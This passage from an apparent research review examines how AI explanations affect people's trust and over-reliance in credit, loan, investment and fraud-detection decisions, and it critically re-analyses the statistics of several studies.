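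It is hard to guess the direction of the bias in the credit result. People may look at explanations mainly when they have doubts. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether students would drop out of university. They spent only about half as long considering the AI's advice when it matched their own first choice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the cases where they reported using the evidence provided and in 64% of the others. If the people who requested credit arguments were similarly sceptical, this self-selection would have hidden part of the arguments' effect.

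But the 13 people in the key group were not obviously sceptical. They also rated the chat system friendlier (4.38 against 3.63) and more pleasant (4.00 against 3.33) than the comparison group did, although neither difference was significant after correction. The arguments may have made the conversations more enjoyable, or people who already enjoyed the conversations may have asked for more arguments and given higher ratings overall.

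The researchers could remove this problem by using their existing data to compare all the conversations where arguments were available with all those where they were not. Montgomery and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, known as intention to treat, which measures the effect of offering the arguments. Dividing that effect by the share of people who accepted the offer (65% in the key group, if the split was even) would estimate the effect on those people, provided that the offer alone changed nothing.

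### Longer conversations and fewer counterfactuals

Conversations in which people received arguments averaged 13.8 turns, compared with 10.5 when they did not. Nearly all of the difference came from the diabetes scenario, where the averages were 15.2 and 9.5. In the credit scenario they were 12.1 and 11.4, and the difference was not significant. Here too, people may have sorted themselves into the two groups. Arguments may have prolonged the conversations, but someone who keeps asking questions also has more chances to come across an argument.

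Feustel and colleagues compared the types of explanation people used in conversations with and without access to arguments. People saw counterfactual explanations in 71% of the conversations without access and 36% of those with it. They used the bar charts in 90% of conversations in both groups. The researchers suggest that arguments may replace counterfactuals.

Part of the drop follows from Athena's programming. After the bar chart, it offers an argument if it has one and a counterfactual only if it doesn't, so it offered counterfactuals more often to people without access to arguments. The figures therefore don't show which kind of explanation people preferred. The drop could still affect whether people spot errors, since counterfactuals from a flipped model can look strange. Even a novice might become suspicious of a counterfactual in which an applicant would have been accepted with smaller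 savings.

### The case for persuasion

Feustel and colleagues interpret the credit result as a sign that the explanations persuaded people. They argue that people may assume a prediction is correct when an explanation sounds authoritative, particularly in a familiar field such as finance. They suggest that a system should signal uncertainty or encourage people to reflect when the model's confidence is low.

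The four main results in the table don't fit well with the idea that arguments make any prediction look better supported, which should have raised agreement with both models in both scenarios. Agreement rose clearly only for the flipped credit model, and less certainly for the correct diabetes model. People who received credit arguments agreed more with the flipped model than with the correct one, which neither persuasion nor checking explains. Familiarity with the subject might account for some of this, but the researchers didn't measure it. They also didn't report a test of whether the effect of arguments differed between the models or the scenarios, and one significant result beside several non-significant ones doesn't establish that it did.

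Chance is a simpler explanation. The p-value for the credit result was 0.011 before correction. The researchers multiplied it by three to correct for three comparisons (credit, diabetes and the two combined), but they made those comparisons for two models and two statements, 12 in all. Multiplying by 12 gives 0.13, which is not significant. That correction is strict because the 12 tests overlap, but the researchers had also predicted a change in the opposite direction. With 13 people in the group, a few unusually high ratings could account for much of the difference.

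Other experiments make it more plausible that explanations persuade people. Spillner and colleagues gave people the same feature-importance information as highlights, a bar chart or text, without any domain knowledge. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants with no experience of AI who read the text switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases where it was right and 73% where it was wrong. The text often changed their minds but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. For participants with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%. These comparisons are descriptive, but they are based on the decisions people made.

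Wording also affected how people judged Athena. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025), 20 people compared some of Athena's original replies with versions that a language model had written. The 11 laypeople generally preferred the language model's versions, even for explanations of feature importance. For those explanations, the AI specialists among the raters gave the language model's versions 2.35 out of 5 for factual correctness and the originals 4.55.

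The credit experiment did not measure reliance. Participants made no decision that a wrong prediction could make worse, and they earned nothing for noticing an error. They could enter any values on the form, so there was no real borrower or patient to check the prediction against. A flipped model tends to accept weak applicants, and someone who entered modest finances and received a loan might agree with the decision just because they liked it. An agreement rating of 4.15 is therefore closer to a measure of subjective trust than of over-reliance.

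The benefit of conversation can look smaller when studies measure performance. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared an LLM-based assistant with a fixed set of questions and answers. Participants identified the model's errors about equally well with the assistant (0.34) and the fixed set (0.31), and their own predictions were about equally accurate.

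## Loan and investment experiments without added expert rules

In the Athena experiment, people rated predictions but made no decisions. In five other experiments, people decided whether to approve a loan, invest in a borrower or trade a stock, with advice from an AI. The researchers were not testing expert rules, and their explanations mostly describe how the model behaves, so the results offer a baseline for judging what expert knowledge adds. The explanations often changed how much advice people followed, but they did not clearly improve decisions in any of the loan tasks.

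### The same advice with and without explanations

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 online participants to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven features such as income, loan amount and whether the applicant had a credit history. For each applicant, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and decided again. The AI was right about seven of the ten. In an earlier trial, 20 people without AI advice were right about 60% of the time, so participants stood to gain from the advice. Participants earned £4, plus 5p for each correct decision.

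One group saw only the prediction. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature importance, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details to see a new prediction. Three more groups received the same explanations through a chat. The first chat group picked questions from a menu. The second did the same, but the chat also prompted them to compare the AI's reasons with the three features that had mattered most in their own first decision. The third typed questions to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. The researchers added this last group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan.

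He and colleagues report how often each group agreed with the AI and how often it was correct. These two figures are enough to work out how much right and wrong advice people followed. Let R be the share of right predictions that a group followed, and W the share of wrong ones. With an AI that is right 70% of the time,

agreement = 0.7R + 0.3W

accuracy = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − W).

The group that saw only the prediction agreed with the AI on 74% of decisions and was correct on 62%. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.12 = 0.6W − 0.3, so W is 70% and R is about 76%. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups, next to the relative measures the researchers report.

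| Group | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chat | 67% | 90% | 87% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chat with prompts | 64% | 85% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 87% | 93% | 48% | 11% |

All four groups with explanations followed more right advice and more wrong advice than the group that saw only the prediction, as the persuasion hypothesis predicts. Relative self-reliance fell significantly in all four. Relative AI reliance rose significantly only with the menu chat, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). People who saw only the prediction followed right advice slightly more often than wrong advice. With explanations, that gap shrank or disappeared,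 and it reversed in the GPT-4 group.

Prompting people to compare their own reasons with the AI's, which is close to checking, did not significantly change trust or appropriate reliance compared with the plain menu chat. A novice who gave income a lot of weight and learns that the AI gave it little still doesn't know which of them is right.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation believe they understand the system better than they do. In support of this, participants who rated their understanding higher tended to keep fewer of their right answers. Among the groups given explanations, the GPT-4 group was also the worst at naming the features that had most influenced the AI. Trust changed less than behaviour. Explanations raised ratings of how understandable and predictable the AI was, but not of its reliability or of trust in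 general. The researchers also conclude that the chat improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but neither difference was significant.

Fatigue may also have contributed. The group with only the prediction took 22 minutes on average, while the GPT-4 group took 62 minutes for the same basic pay. People using the chat had to look at two kinds of explanation before moving on from each loan. Someone in the second half of an hour-long task may accept the AI's answer just to finish. The bonus gave them little reason not to, since following every prediction would have earned them 35p, about 3p more than the average participant earned.

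An earlier pilot study showed a weaker version of this pattern for one kind of explanation. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 121 online participants 12 loan applications from LendingClub, with six features each. The AI's recommendation appeared from the start and was wrong for four of the 12. Participants earned $1.50, plus 4 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation, another saw feature importance, and a third saw predicted outcomes, which were the model's estimates of how much money the lender would make or lose by lending and by not lending.

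People who saw predicted outcomes followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% for those who saw only the recommendation and 62.5% for those who saw feature importance. They also followed slightly more of the correct recommendations (84%, compared with 80% and 82%). Accuracy was almost identical across the three groups, ranging from 65.5% to 66.9%. The difference in how often people followed wrong recommendations could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and Jakubik and colleagues present it as preliminary.

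Most of the extra reliance came from cases where the model predicted a loss. People followed about 81% of the recommendations that came with a predicted loss, compared with 71% and 68% in the other two groups (p = 0.08). The researchers had expected this because prospect theory holds that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If the pattern is real, red-flag alerts, which also draw attention to a possible loss, could make people more willing to refuse a loan whether or not they have checked the reason for the alert.

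Feature importance had almost no effect in Jakubik and colleagues' pilot, whereas every set of explanations increased reliance in He and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the pilot showed the model's overall feature importance, which is the same for every applicant and so couldn't make any particular recommendation look better supported.

### Rules that describe the model

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used the same public loan dataset as He and colleagues, but compared styles of explanation. Its 288 online participants first practised on eight loan requests, learning the right answer after each one, and then decided eight more without feedback. They earned £2.70, plus 12p for each correct decision in the second set. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction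 and its 83% accuracy on test data. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation: similar past cases, feature importance, counterfactuals or a rule.

The rules look like expert rules, but they come from a program called Anchors, which searches for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. In an invented example, it might find that the model almost always predicts rejection when an applicant has no credit history and wants a loan above a certain size. Participants saw each rule with its precision, which is how often the model makes that prediction when the conditions hold, and its coverage, which is the share of cases that meet the conditions. Cau and Spano set the program to look for rules with a precision of at least 95%.

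Precision here measures how often a rule matches the model's predictions, not how borrowers behave, so even a rule with 99% precision may reproduce a false pattern. Twelve participants found the rules useful, but another 12 found them hard to understand and said they lacked reasoning. Ten of those who saw feature importance wanted to know why the features were weighted as they were.

No style of explanation significantly improved accuracy by Cau and Spano's own standard, which required a p-value below 0.01 because they tested several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by feature importance (p = 0.035), which they had expected to work best. They still conclude that counterfactuals raised accuracy overall, based partly on a later analysis that separated loans where the AI was right from loans where it was wrong.

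From that analysis, the researchers suggest that counterfactuals increased reliance and may also have lowered accuracy on loans where the AI was right. But reliance can't rise while accuracy falls on those loans, because following the AI means answering correctly. The numbers make more sense as a comparison between the two kinds of loan. On that reading, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right, as the checking hypothesis predicts. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis, each group had only 48 people, and participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance.

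Cau and Spano also tested whether people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, made better use of explanations. They split participants at the median score and found no difference between the two halves in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. Both halves ranked the applicant's details as the most important information, followed by the explanation and then the information about the AI. Disliking mental effort therefore does not fully explain why participants missed the AI's errors. Most had little or no experience of loan approval, and thinking harder would not give them the knowledge they lacked.

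The stock-trading experiment in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) may have come closer to testing expert rules. The researchers asked 184 people to decide whether to buy or sell four stocks. Participants saw a price chart with technical indicators (standard statistics that traders calculate from past prices), the AI's prediction of whether the price would rise or fall over the next week, and the AI's confidence. The researchers compared no explanation with three styles of explanation. Inductive explanations show similar examples, abductive ones show the features that best account for the prediction, and deductive ones apply a general rule.

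When the AI was confident, people made better trades with abductive or deductive explanations than with inductive ones, and they agreed with the AI more when it was right. Cau and Spano add that when the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more with inductive explanations than with the other two.

This study is a partial test of expert rules only if its deductive rules came from traders. A trader's rule might be that a stock that has risen very fast tends to fall back, while a rule extracted from the model might be that it predicts a fall whenever a certain indicator passes a certain value. The two could look the same on the screen. Cau and Spano call the deductive explanations "rule-based", but they use the same term for their own Anchors rules, so the term does not establish that the explanations stated traders' knowledge. Unless that is established, the study can't count as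 evidence about expert rules. Even if the rules did come from traders, the result would not show that rules add anything to feature importance, because the reported benefit also appeared with abductive explanations, which show only features.

### What investors learned from the model

Explanations of a model can also change what people believe about borrowers. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this with an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and either keeps them or passes them to a borrower. The investor ends with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study at a German university, and the researchers paid some of them according to the results.

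Before each decision, the investor saw ten of the borrower's traits. Five were standard personality measures, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The others were competitiveness, patience, gender, and whether the borrower had younger or older siblings. The 607 participants first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 decisions about other borrowers with help from an AI that was right about 70% of the time. Half also saw feature importance, shown as a green or red bar beside each trait. Finally, they decided alone again about the first ten borrowers. They never learned whether a borrower had repaid, so any new beliefs about the traits had to come from the AI or their own reflection.

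These results come from a working paper, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021). Competitiveness had the longest bars on average and counted against repayment. The bars for patience, which counted in favour of repayment, and being male, which counted against it, were about half as long. People who saw the bars adjusted their decisions to match. A one-standard-deviation rise in competitiveness reduced their chance of investing by 7.9 percentage points more than it did for people who saw only the prediction. The equivalent shifts were 4.9 points for gender and 3.9 for patience. The weight people gave to agreeableness, which had short bars, fell by 4.7 points.

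Some of these changes lasted after the AI was removed. People who had seen the bars continued to give extra weight to competitiveness, gender and patience, but agreeableness returned to its original place among the traits that mattered most to them. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, since people kept the lessons that agreed with their earlier beliefs and dropped the one that contradicted a strong belief. The lasting changes appeared mainly among participants who thought the AI was right at least 75% of the time. In the 2023 article, Bauer and colleagues also report lasting changes in a second experiment, in which 153 German property professionals estimated apartment prices.

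Feature importance therefore gave novices something that worked like an expert rule. They came to believe that competitive men are a bad risk and applied this belief to new decisions. But no expert had examined it, and it came from a model that was wrong three times in ten. This complicates the comparison with expert knowledge, because people who see only feature importance may form their own rules from the bars. An expert rule might then help most by correcting any false rules they form, though the agreeableness result suggests that people drop a strong belief only while they can see the contrary evidence.

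Explanations also made people override the AI more often (in 27.8% of decisions, compared with 22.6% without them), the opposite of what He and colleagues found. A difference in trust can't explain this, because both groups estimated the AI's accuracy at just over 70%. The working paper combines overrides of correct and incorrect predictions into one rate, so it does not show how often people overrode each kind. If the AI was right 70% of the time and the extra overrides were random, they would have reduced the accuracy of decisions by about two percentage points.

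### How the design changes what counts as over-reliance

The four experiments with borrowers look similar, but they differ in ways that affect how much over-reliance they can find.

| Experiment | Payoff for the decision | Applicants to refuse | Wrong advice | Decision alone first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 5p if correct | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Yes, on the same loan |
| Cau and Spano | 12p if correct | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | No |
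| Jakubik and colleagues | 4 cents if correct | About 20% defaulted in the source data | 4 of 12 | No |
| Bauer and colleagues | Keep 10 units, or invest and end with 20 or 0 | Depends on the real choices of 50 borrowers | About 3 in 10 | Yes, but on other borrowers |

The experiments also differ in what counts as wrong advice. Both He and colleagues and Cau and Spano used a dataset in which the recorded outcome is whether the loan request was accepted. The AI is wrong when its advice differs from the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower would have repaid. Jakubik and colleagues estimated the return from lending and from not lending, and counted the option with the higher estimate as correct, so a participant could fund a loan that the borrower repaid and still be marked wrong. The investment game is the only experiment in which the right answer depends on what the borrower chose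 to do.

**Payoffs.** Suppose a lender gains G if a loan is repaid and loses L if it isn't, and the chance of repayment is p. Lending pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when

p > L / (G + L).

In the investment game, G and L are both 10 units, so investing pays when repayment is more likely than not. A flat bonus for each correct answer gives the same threshold. On the $1,000 LendingClub loan described earlier, the lender can gain $179 or lose up to $1,000, so the threshold is about 85%. If a borrower has a 70% chance of repaying, an AI that predicts the more likely outcome will predict repayment. A participant who earns 5p per correct answer should follow that prediction, but a lender with real money at stake should refuse the loan. An experimenter who grades by outcome would usually record the refusal as under-reliance.

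Equal payoffs also give every mistake the same weight, although a default costs a real lender far more than a missed good loan. In the experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, participants saw predicted losses in dollars but earned the same 4 cents for any correct answer, so they may have been avoiding losses they would never bear.

People in the investment game may also override the AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A cautious participant may keep the 10 units even though the AI predicts repayment, and a generous one may invest despite a predicted default because the borrower gains either way. The instructions, which Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz reproduce in their supplement, explain the borrower's earnings as well as the investor's. They describe the AI's performance by its recall, the share of borrowers who would repay that it correctly identifies. Its recall was 79.3%, but an AI that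 predicted repayment for everyone would have a recall of 100%.

**Base rates.** A participant who ignores the AI and approves 80% of applicants at random, because most borrowers repay, will still agree on average with 80% of its wrong approvals and 20% of its wrong refusals. This agreement would count as over-reliance. In the study by He and colleagues, where the AI made two wrong refusals and one wrong approval, the participant would appear to follow 40% of its wrong advice. The figure would be 50% in Jakubik and colleagues' study, where the AI made two errors of each kind, and 60% in Cau and Spano's, where it made one wrong refusal and two wrong approvals.

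Whether following the AI improves accuracy also depends on the base rate. Half of the applicants in He and colleagues' task are bad, so an AI with 70% accuracy does better than approving everyone, which is right 50% of the time. But if 80% of borrowers repay, as in the LendingClub data, approving everyone is right more often than that AI.

In He and colleagues' study, participants could expect to be right about 60% of the time alone, compared with 70% for the AI. Anyone who couldn't tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones would have done best to follow them all. This is 100% over-reliance by the usual measure but appropriate reliance by Fok and Weld's standard.

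Much of the over-reliance in Cau and Spano's experiment came from their choice of loans. They told participants that the AI was 83% accurate, then selected loans on which it was right 62.5% of the time. The AI was right on only two of the four loans where it was highly confident, but on three of the four where it was not. People followed about 84% of the confident predictions and 61% of the others. Favoring confident predictions is sensible with most models, but here it led people with AI advice to follow 77% of the wrong predictions and only 69% of the right ones. They were correct 52% of the time, which is little better than chance and worse than if they had always followed the AI. They did have some warning, because the AI was wrong just as often in the practice round, where they saw the right answers.

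When people decide alone first, researchers can use the relative measures, which make changes look larger, as in the 100-case example. In He and colleagues' experiment, explanations caused a rise of 15 to 23 percentage points in the share of wrong advice that people followed, and a rise of 28 to 46 points in the share of right initial answers that people gave up when the AI was wrong. Researchers could report either range as the effect of explanations on over-reliance.

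When the advice appears from the start, researchers need a group without AI to estimate how many of the errors people would have made anyway. Cau and Spano had such a group, but Jakubik and colleagues did not. In the investment game, the borrowers people assessed alone were different from those they assessed with AI, so researchers cannot tell which decisions the AI changed. The over-reliance rates from these experiments are therefore poor benchmarks for other tasks, including the Waterloo lending simulator. It is safer to compare groups within the same experiment, because they faced the same loans, errors and payoffs.

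## Lenders and bank advisers who supply the expertise themselves

In most of the laboratory loan tasks, novices judged an AI's output. A lender can instead have an expert check the output and make the final decision. Three studies examined this arrangement with real credit decisions. In a fourth, experts endorsed investment advice for a bank's customers.

An expert rule written into a system applies the same way to every case, and anyone can inspect it. But it can only use information that somebody thought to collect. A loan officer can call an applicant who wants to open a café, ask who will run it, and decide that the usual warning about new businesses doesn't apply. But officers also get tired, favor people they have ties to, and approve weak loans to meet targets.

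The officer's impressions from such a call, such as whether the applicant's plan sounds credible, are soft information, or qualitative knowledge that is not in the data. Income and payment records are hard information. Soft information comes from outside the features and the prediction, so in Guo and colleagues' proof it can raise the best possible payoff, which a feature-importance explanation cannot do. A real loan officer might still make worse decisions with soft information, although an ideal decision-maker never would.

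### When loan officers overrule an algorithm

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about each applicant, and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, evaluators first decided alone, then decided again after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. Their final decisions were better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's recommendations.

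It is hard to improve on an accurate algorithm by overruling it. If the algorithm is right on 85 of 100 applications, an evaluator who overrules 20 recommendations at random will correct about three errors and make about 17 new ones. Overruling helps only if more than half of the overruled recommendations are wrong. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

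Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when their way of making decisions differed from its own, but these extra disagreements did not improve the results. They also disagreed more often when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent, and these disagreements were more likely to be right. In a hypothetical example, the algorithm recommends approving a loan even though most of the factors it highlights point to default. An evaluator can notice this without having any information about the applicant that the algorithm lacks.

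This fits the checking hypothesis, but the researchers did not assign the inconsistencies at random. An algorithm may be wrong more often when its signals conflict. If so, overruling it in those cases would help even if the evaluator added no expertise. The introduction to the ASU interview describes officers as "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations, but the experiment doesn't show that telling officers to be skeptical improves their decisions.

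Showing the algorithm's reasons helped when evaluators had rich information and hurt when they had little. Lu told ASU News that showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed but made their disagreements more selective, which seems to describe the rich-information condition. An evaluator with only a few facts about an applicant has little to check the reasons against.

The fairness effect Lu describes is that evaluators working with the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer qualified applicants, without approving significantly more people who went on to default. This is fairer to qualified applicants in general, but the result doesn't cover differences between groups such as men and women. Lu's research page describes a related experiment with Zhang, *1+1>2?*, that did look at gender. When evaluators had both extensive information and the machine's explanations, their involvement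 reduced defaults compared with the machine alone and narrowed gender gaps, but they added nothing when they had only one of the two.

### A slider for adjusting credit limits

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods now and lets the business customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time. The platform turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit.

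On November 30, 2018, the researchers gave a random half of these lenders a slider for moving the recommended limit up or down. The platform told them to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other lenders still saw a fixed recommendation. Both groups could already depart from the recommendation, within bounds their employers set, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Afterward, departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more in the group with the slider.

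The lenders with the slider moved credit between customers without extending more overall. Over the next three months, their customers' payment behavior and credit scores, weighted by the amount lent, improved more than those of the other group's customers. This suggests the lenders had moved credit towards customers who turned out to be safer.

The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private companies with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The two groups of lenders did equally well on public companies and on private companies with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues infer that current models can use both financial statements and unconventional public data, which leaves less for a human to add.

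When lenders faced strong competition for a customer, those with the slider did worse on credit risk but saw a larger increase in later sales. They may have accepted more risk to win orders. The model predicted only late payment, so such a choice would look like a mistake if lenders were judged on credit risk alone. *Machine plus man* (2020), the published version, reports in its abstract that lenders with the slider did better overall on both credit risk and sales.

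Random assignment is good evidence that the slider improved lending, but it doesn't show why, and the lenders' private knowledge may not be the reason. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the additional departures were concentrated among newer customers, about whom lenders had less time to gather soft information. Sutherland also considers whether the slider worked by making credit limits more noticeable. The lenders who received it also got an email, a banner on their homepage and access to a webinar, any of which could have prompted them to review their customers. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers and can't have known most of them well.

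### What loan officers' notes reveal

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had more direct evidence of what the experts knew, because they could read loan officers' notes. They did not control which officers had or used soft information, so their results are correlations.

The study covers a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. Chen and colleagues analyzed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. On average, the officers approved larger, longer loans at lower interest rates than the AI recommended.

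The researchers estimated how much profit each loan would have made on the AI's terms and compared this with the actual profit. On average, the officers added profit equal to 0.21% of the amount lent, but they reduced profit on about 43% of loans. The table shows how much more or less they added on loans with each characteristic than on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Characteristic of the loan | Difference in officer's contribution |
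|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Officer approved it at a peak hour | −0.23 |
| Officer approved it around a holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
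| Company's local representative works in a remote area | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The gains associated with soft information were smaller than most of the losses. Loans did worse when the officer came from the borrower's home province, even though such an officer might be expected to understand the borrower better, perhaps because these officers were more lenient. In July 2024, the company began to judge officers by their loans' default rate as well as by the number they approved. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and shared origins with smaller losses. The company also separated its loan and sales departments around that time, which may have contributed.

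The estimates depend heavily on how the researchers calculated the profit the company would have made on the AI's terms. In their example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan, and the officer approved 200,000 at a lower interest rate. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and the company would have made 3,491, so they credit the officer with a gain of 2,442 yuan. But the company made 5.9% on the money it lent, compared with 7.0% on the AI's terms. If it could have lent the other 50,000 to a similar borrower on those terms, it would have made about 6,982, and the officer's decision would have reduced its profit. The researchers' measure is reasonable only if the company had spare money to lend. When they assumed instead that borrowers would draw the same amount, up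 to the AI's limit, only two of the five measures of soft information remained significant.

Miao Liu of Boston College raised two more problems in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The calculation assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. If a borrower defaults because the officer lent too much, the calculation counts the same default against the AI, which hides the officer's most serious mistakes. The data also leave out every application the officers rejected. An officer who hears that the family won't help may refuse the loan, so the soft information in the sample is mostly favorable. Liu expects this to exaggerate the value of soft information.

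The notes may also be a result of the decision, because an officer who wants to lend more than the AI recommends has more to justify. Larger loans also tend to score higher on the profit measure when borrowers repay them. Almost all borrowers in the sample eventually repaid the principal, so the study could not test whether soft information predicts serious losses.

Better evidence from car loans favors the algorithm. In a randomized experiment, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did much worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment did not, however, test humans who had an algorithm's advice.

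Officers may use soft information better if they know which inputs the algorithm has already used. The journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on predicting demand. Participants tended to give their own prediction the same weight whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this problem. A loan officer could likewise learn that the AI's prediction already includes the applicant's bank statements but not a son's offer to help with repayments.

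### A banker's endorsement

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested how customers of a large German savings bank respond when a banker reviews the AI's advice. First, 27 bankers assessed past loans from a peer-to-peer platform, before and after seeing an AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

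The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and analyzed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer considered ten loans, with €100 to invest or keep for each, and decided once before receiving advice and again afterward. A lottery determined who would be paid for one of their decisions. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, another that it came from a banker working with an AI, and a third that it came from a banker. The second and third groups received the same advice, but the researchers didn't tell the third group about the AI. The study therefore can't show how customers would have done with advice from an unaided expert.

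**Willingness to follow advice.** The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. On these loans, customers followed the advice 79% of the time when they thought a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% when they thought it came from the AI alone. With statistical controls, Yang and colleagues estimate the difference at 15.5 percentage points, and it was larger for riskier loans. Customers who knew about the banker but not the AI followed the advice about as often as those who knew about both.

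In a follow-up online experiment, 100 participants received the same advice, with the same stated accuracy, from either an AI or a banker working with one. The researchers conclude that the banker's involvement mainly made people more comfortable relying on the advice. They found no evidence that people followed the banker's advice because they expected it to be more accurate.

An earlier analysis of the bank experiment, published by the same researchers in the research newsletter efl insights (2022), gave less clear results. Customers followed a banker's investment recommendations significantly more often than an AI's, but the difference between a banker working with an AI and the AI alone was not significant. Customers' risk ratings did move closer to the joint advice.

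**Quality of decisions.** Customers who thought a banker had worked with the AI also earned more. Yang and colleagues estimated the difference at 45%, but they used the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to total losses. If defaulted loans returned nothing, the same figure would result from eight more customers in every 100 keeping their €100 instead of losing it, which would raise average earnings by only about €8 per decision. The estimate is also based on the four loans with identical advice, because the analysis gives every other combination of loan and advice its own baseline.

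Customers could have earned more without getting better at judging advice. Both the AI's recommendations and the joint ones were right for seven of the ten loans. If customers followed advice 15.5 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by about six points (0.155 × 0.7 − 0.155 × 0.3). If the advice had been right for only three of the ten loans, the same increase in following it would have lowered their accuracy by about six points. Yang and colleagues warn that a banker's involvement could harm customers when the AI is unreliable.

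Merely mentioning experts may have this effect. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people estimated Airbnb prices. They trusted an algorithm more, and followed more of its advice, when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise. A red-flag alert that cites experienced lenders could also persuade people who never use the rule to check the case. To separate the effect of mentioning experts from the effect of the rule, researchers would need a group that sees the mention without the rule.

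## Red flags in fraud detection, from auditors' checklists to payment analysts

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, and must judge how likely it is that managers have falsified them. A red flag is a sign that they may have, such as a board filled with the chief executive's relatives. Auditors used written lists of red flags long before they had advice from machine learning models. Experiments on these lists therefore show how expert rules affect human judgement when there is no AI advice to follow or reject.

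*Auditor Involvement in the Detection of Fraud* (Albrecht, Cherrington and colleagues, 1980) reviewed earlier research to draw up a checklist of red flags for auditors. The American auditing standard SAS No. 99 later listed 42 red flags. *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness* (Moyes, 2007) explains that the standard groups them by incentive, opportunity and attitude. These groups go back to the criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed about 200 prisoners convicted of fraud, according to *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets* (Chui, 2010). Many red flags are weak evidence of fraud. When Albrecht and Romney asked audit partners in 1986 about 87 red flags in their most recent audits, only about a third helped to predict fraud.

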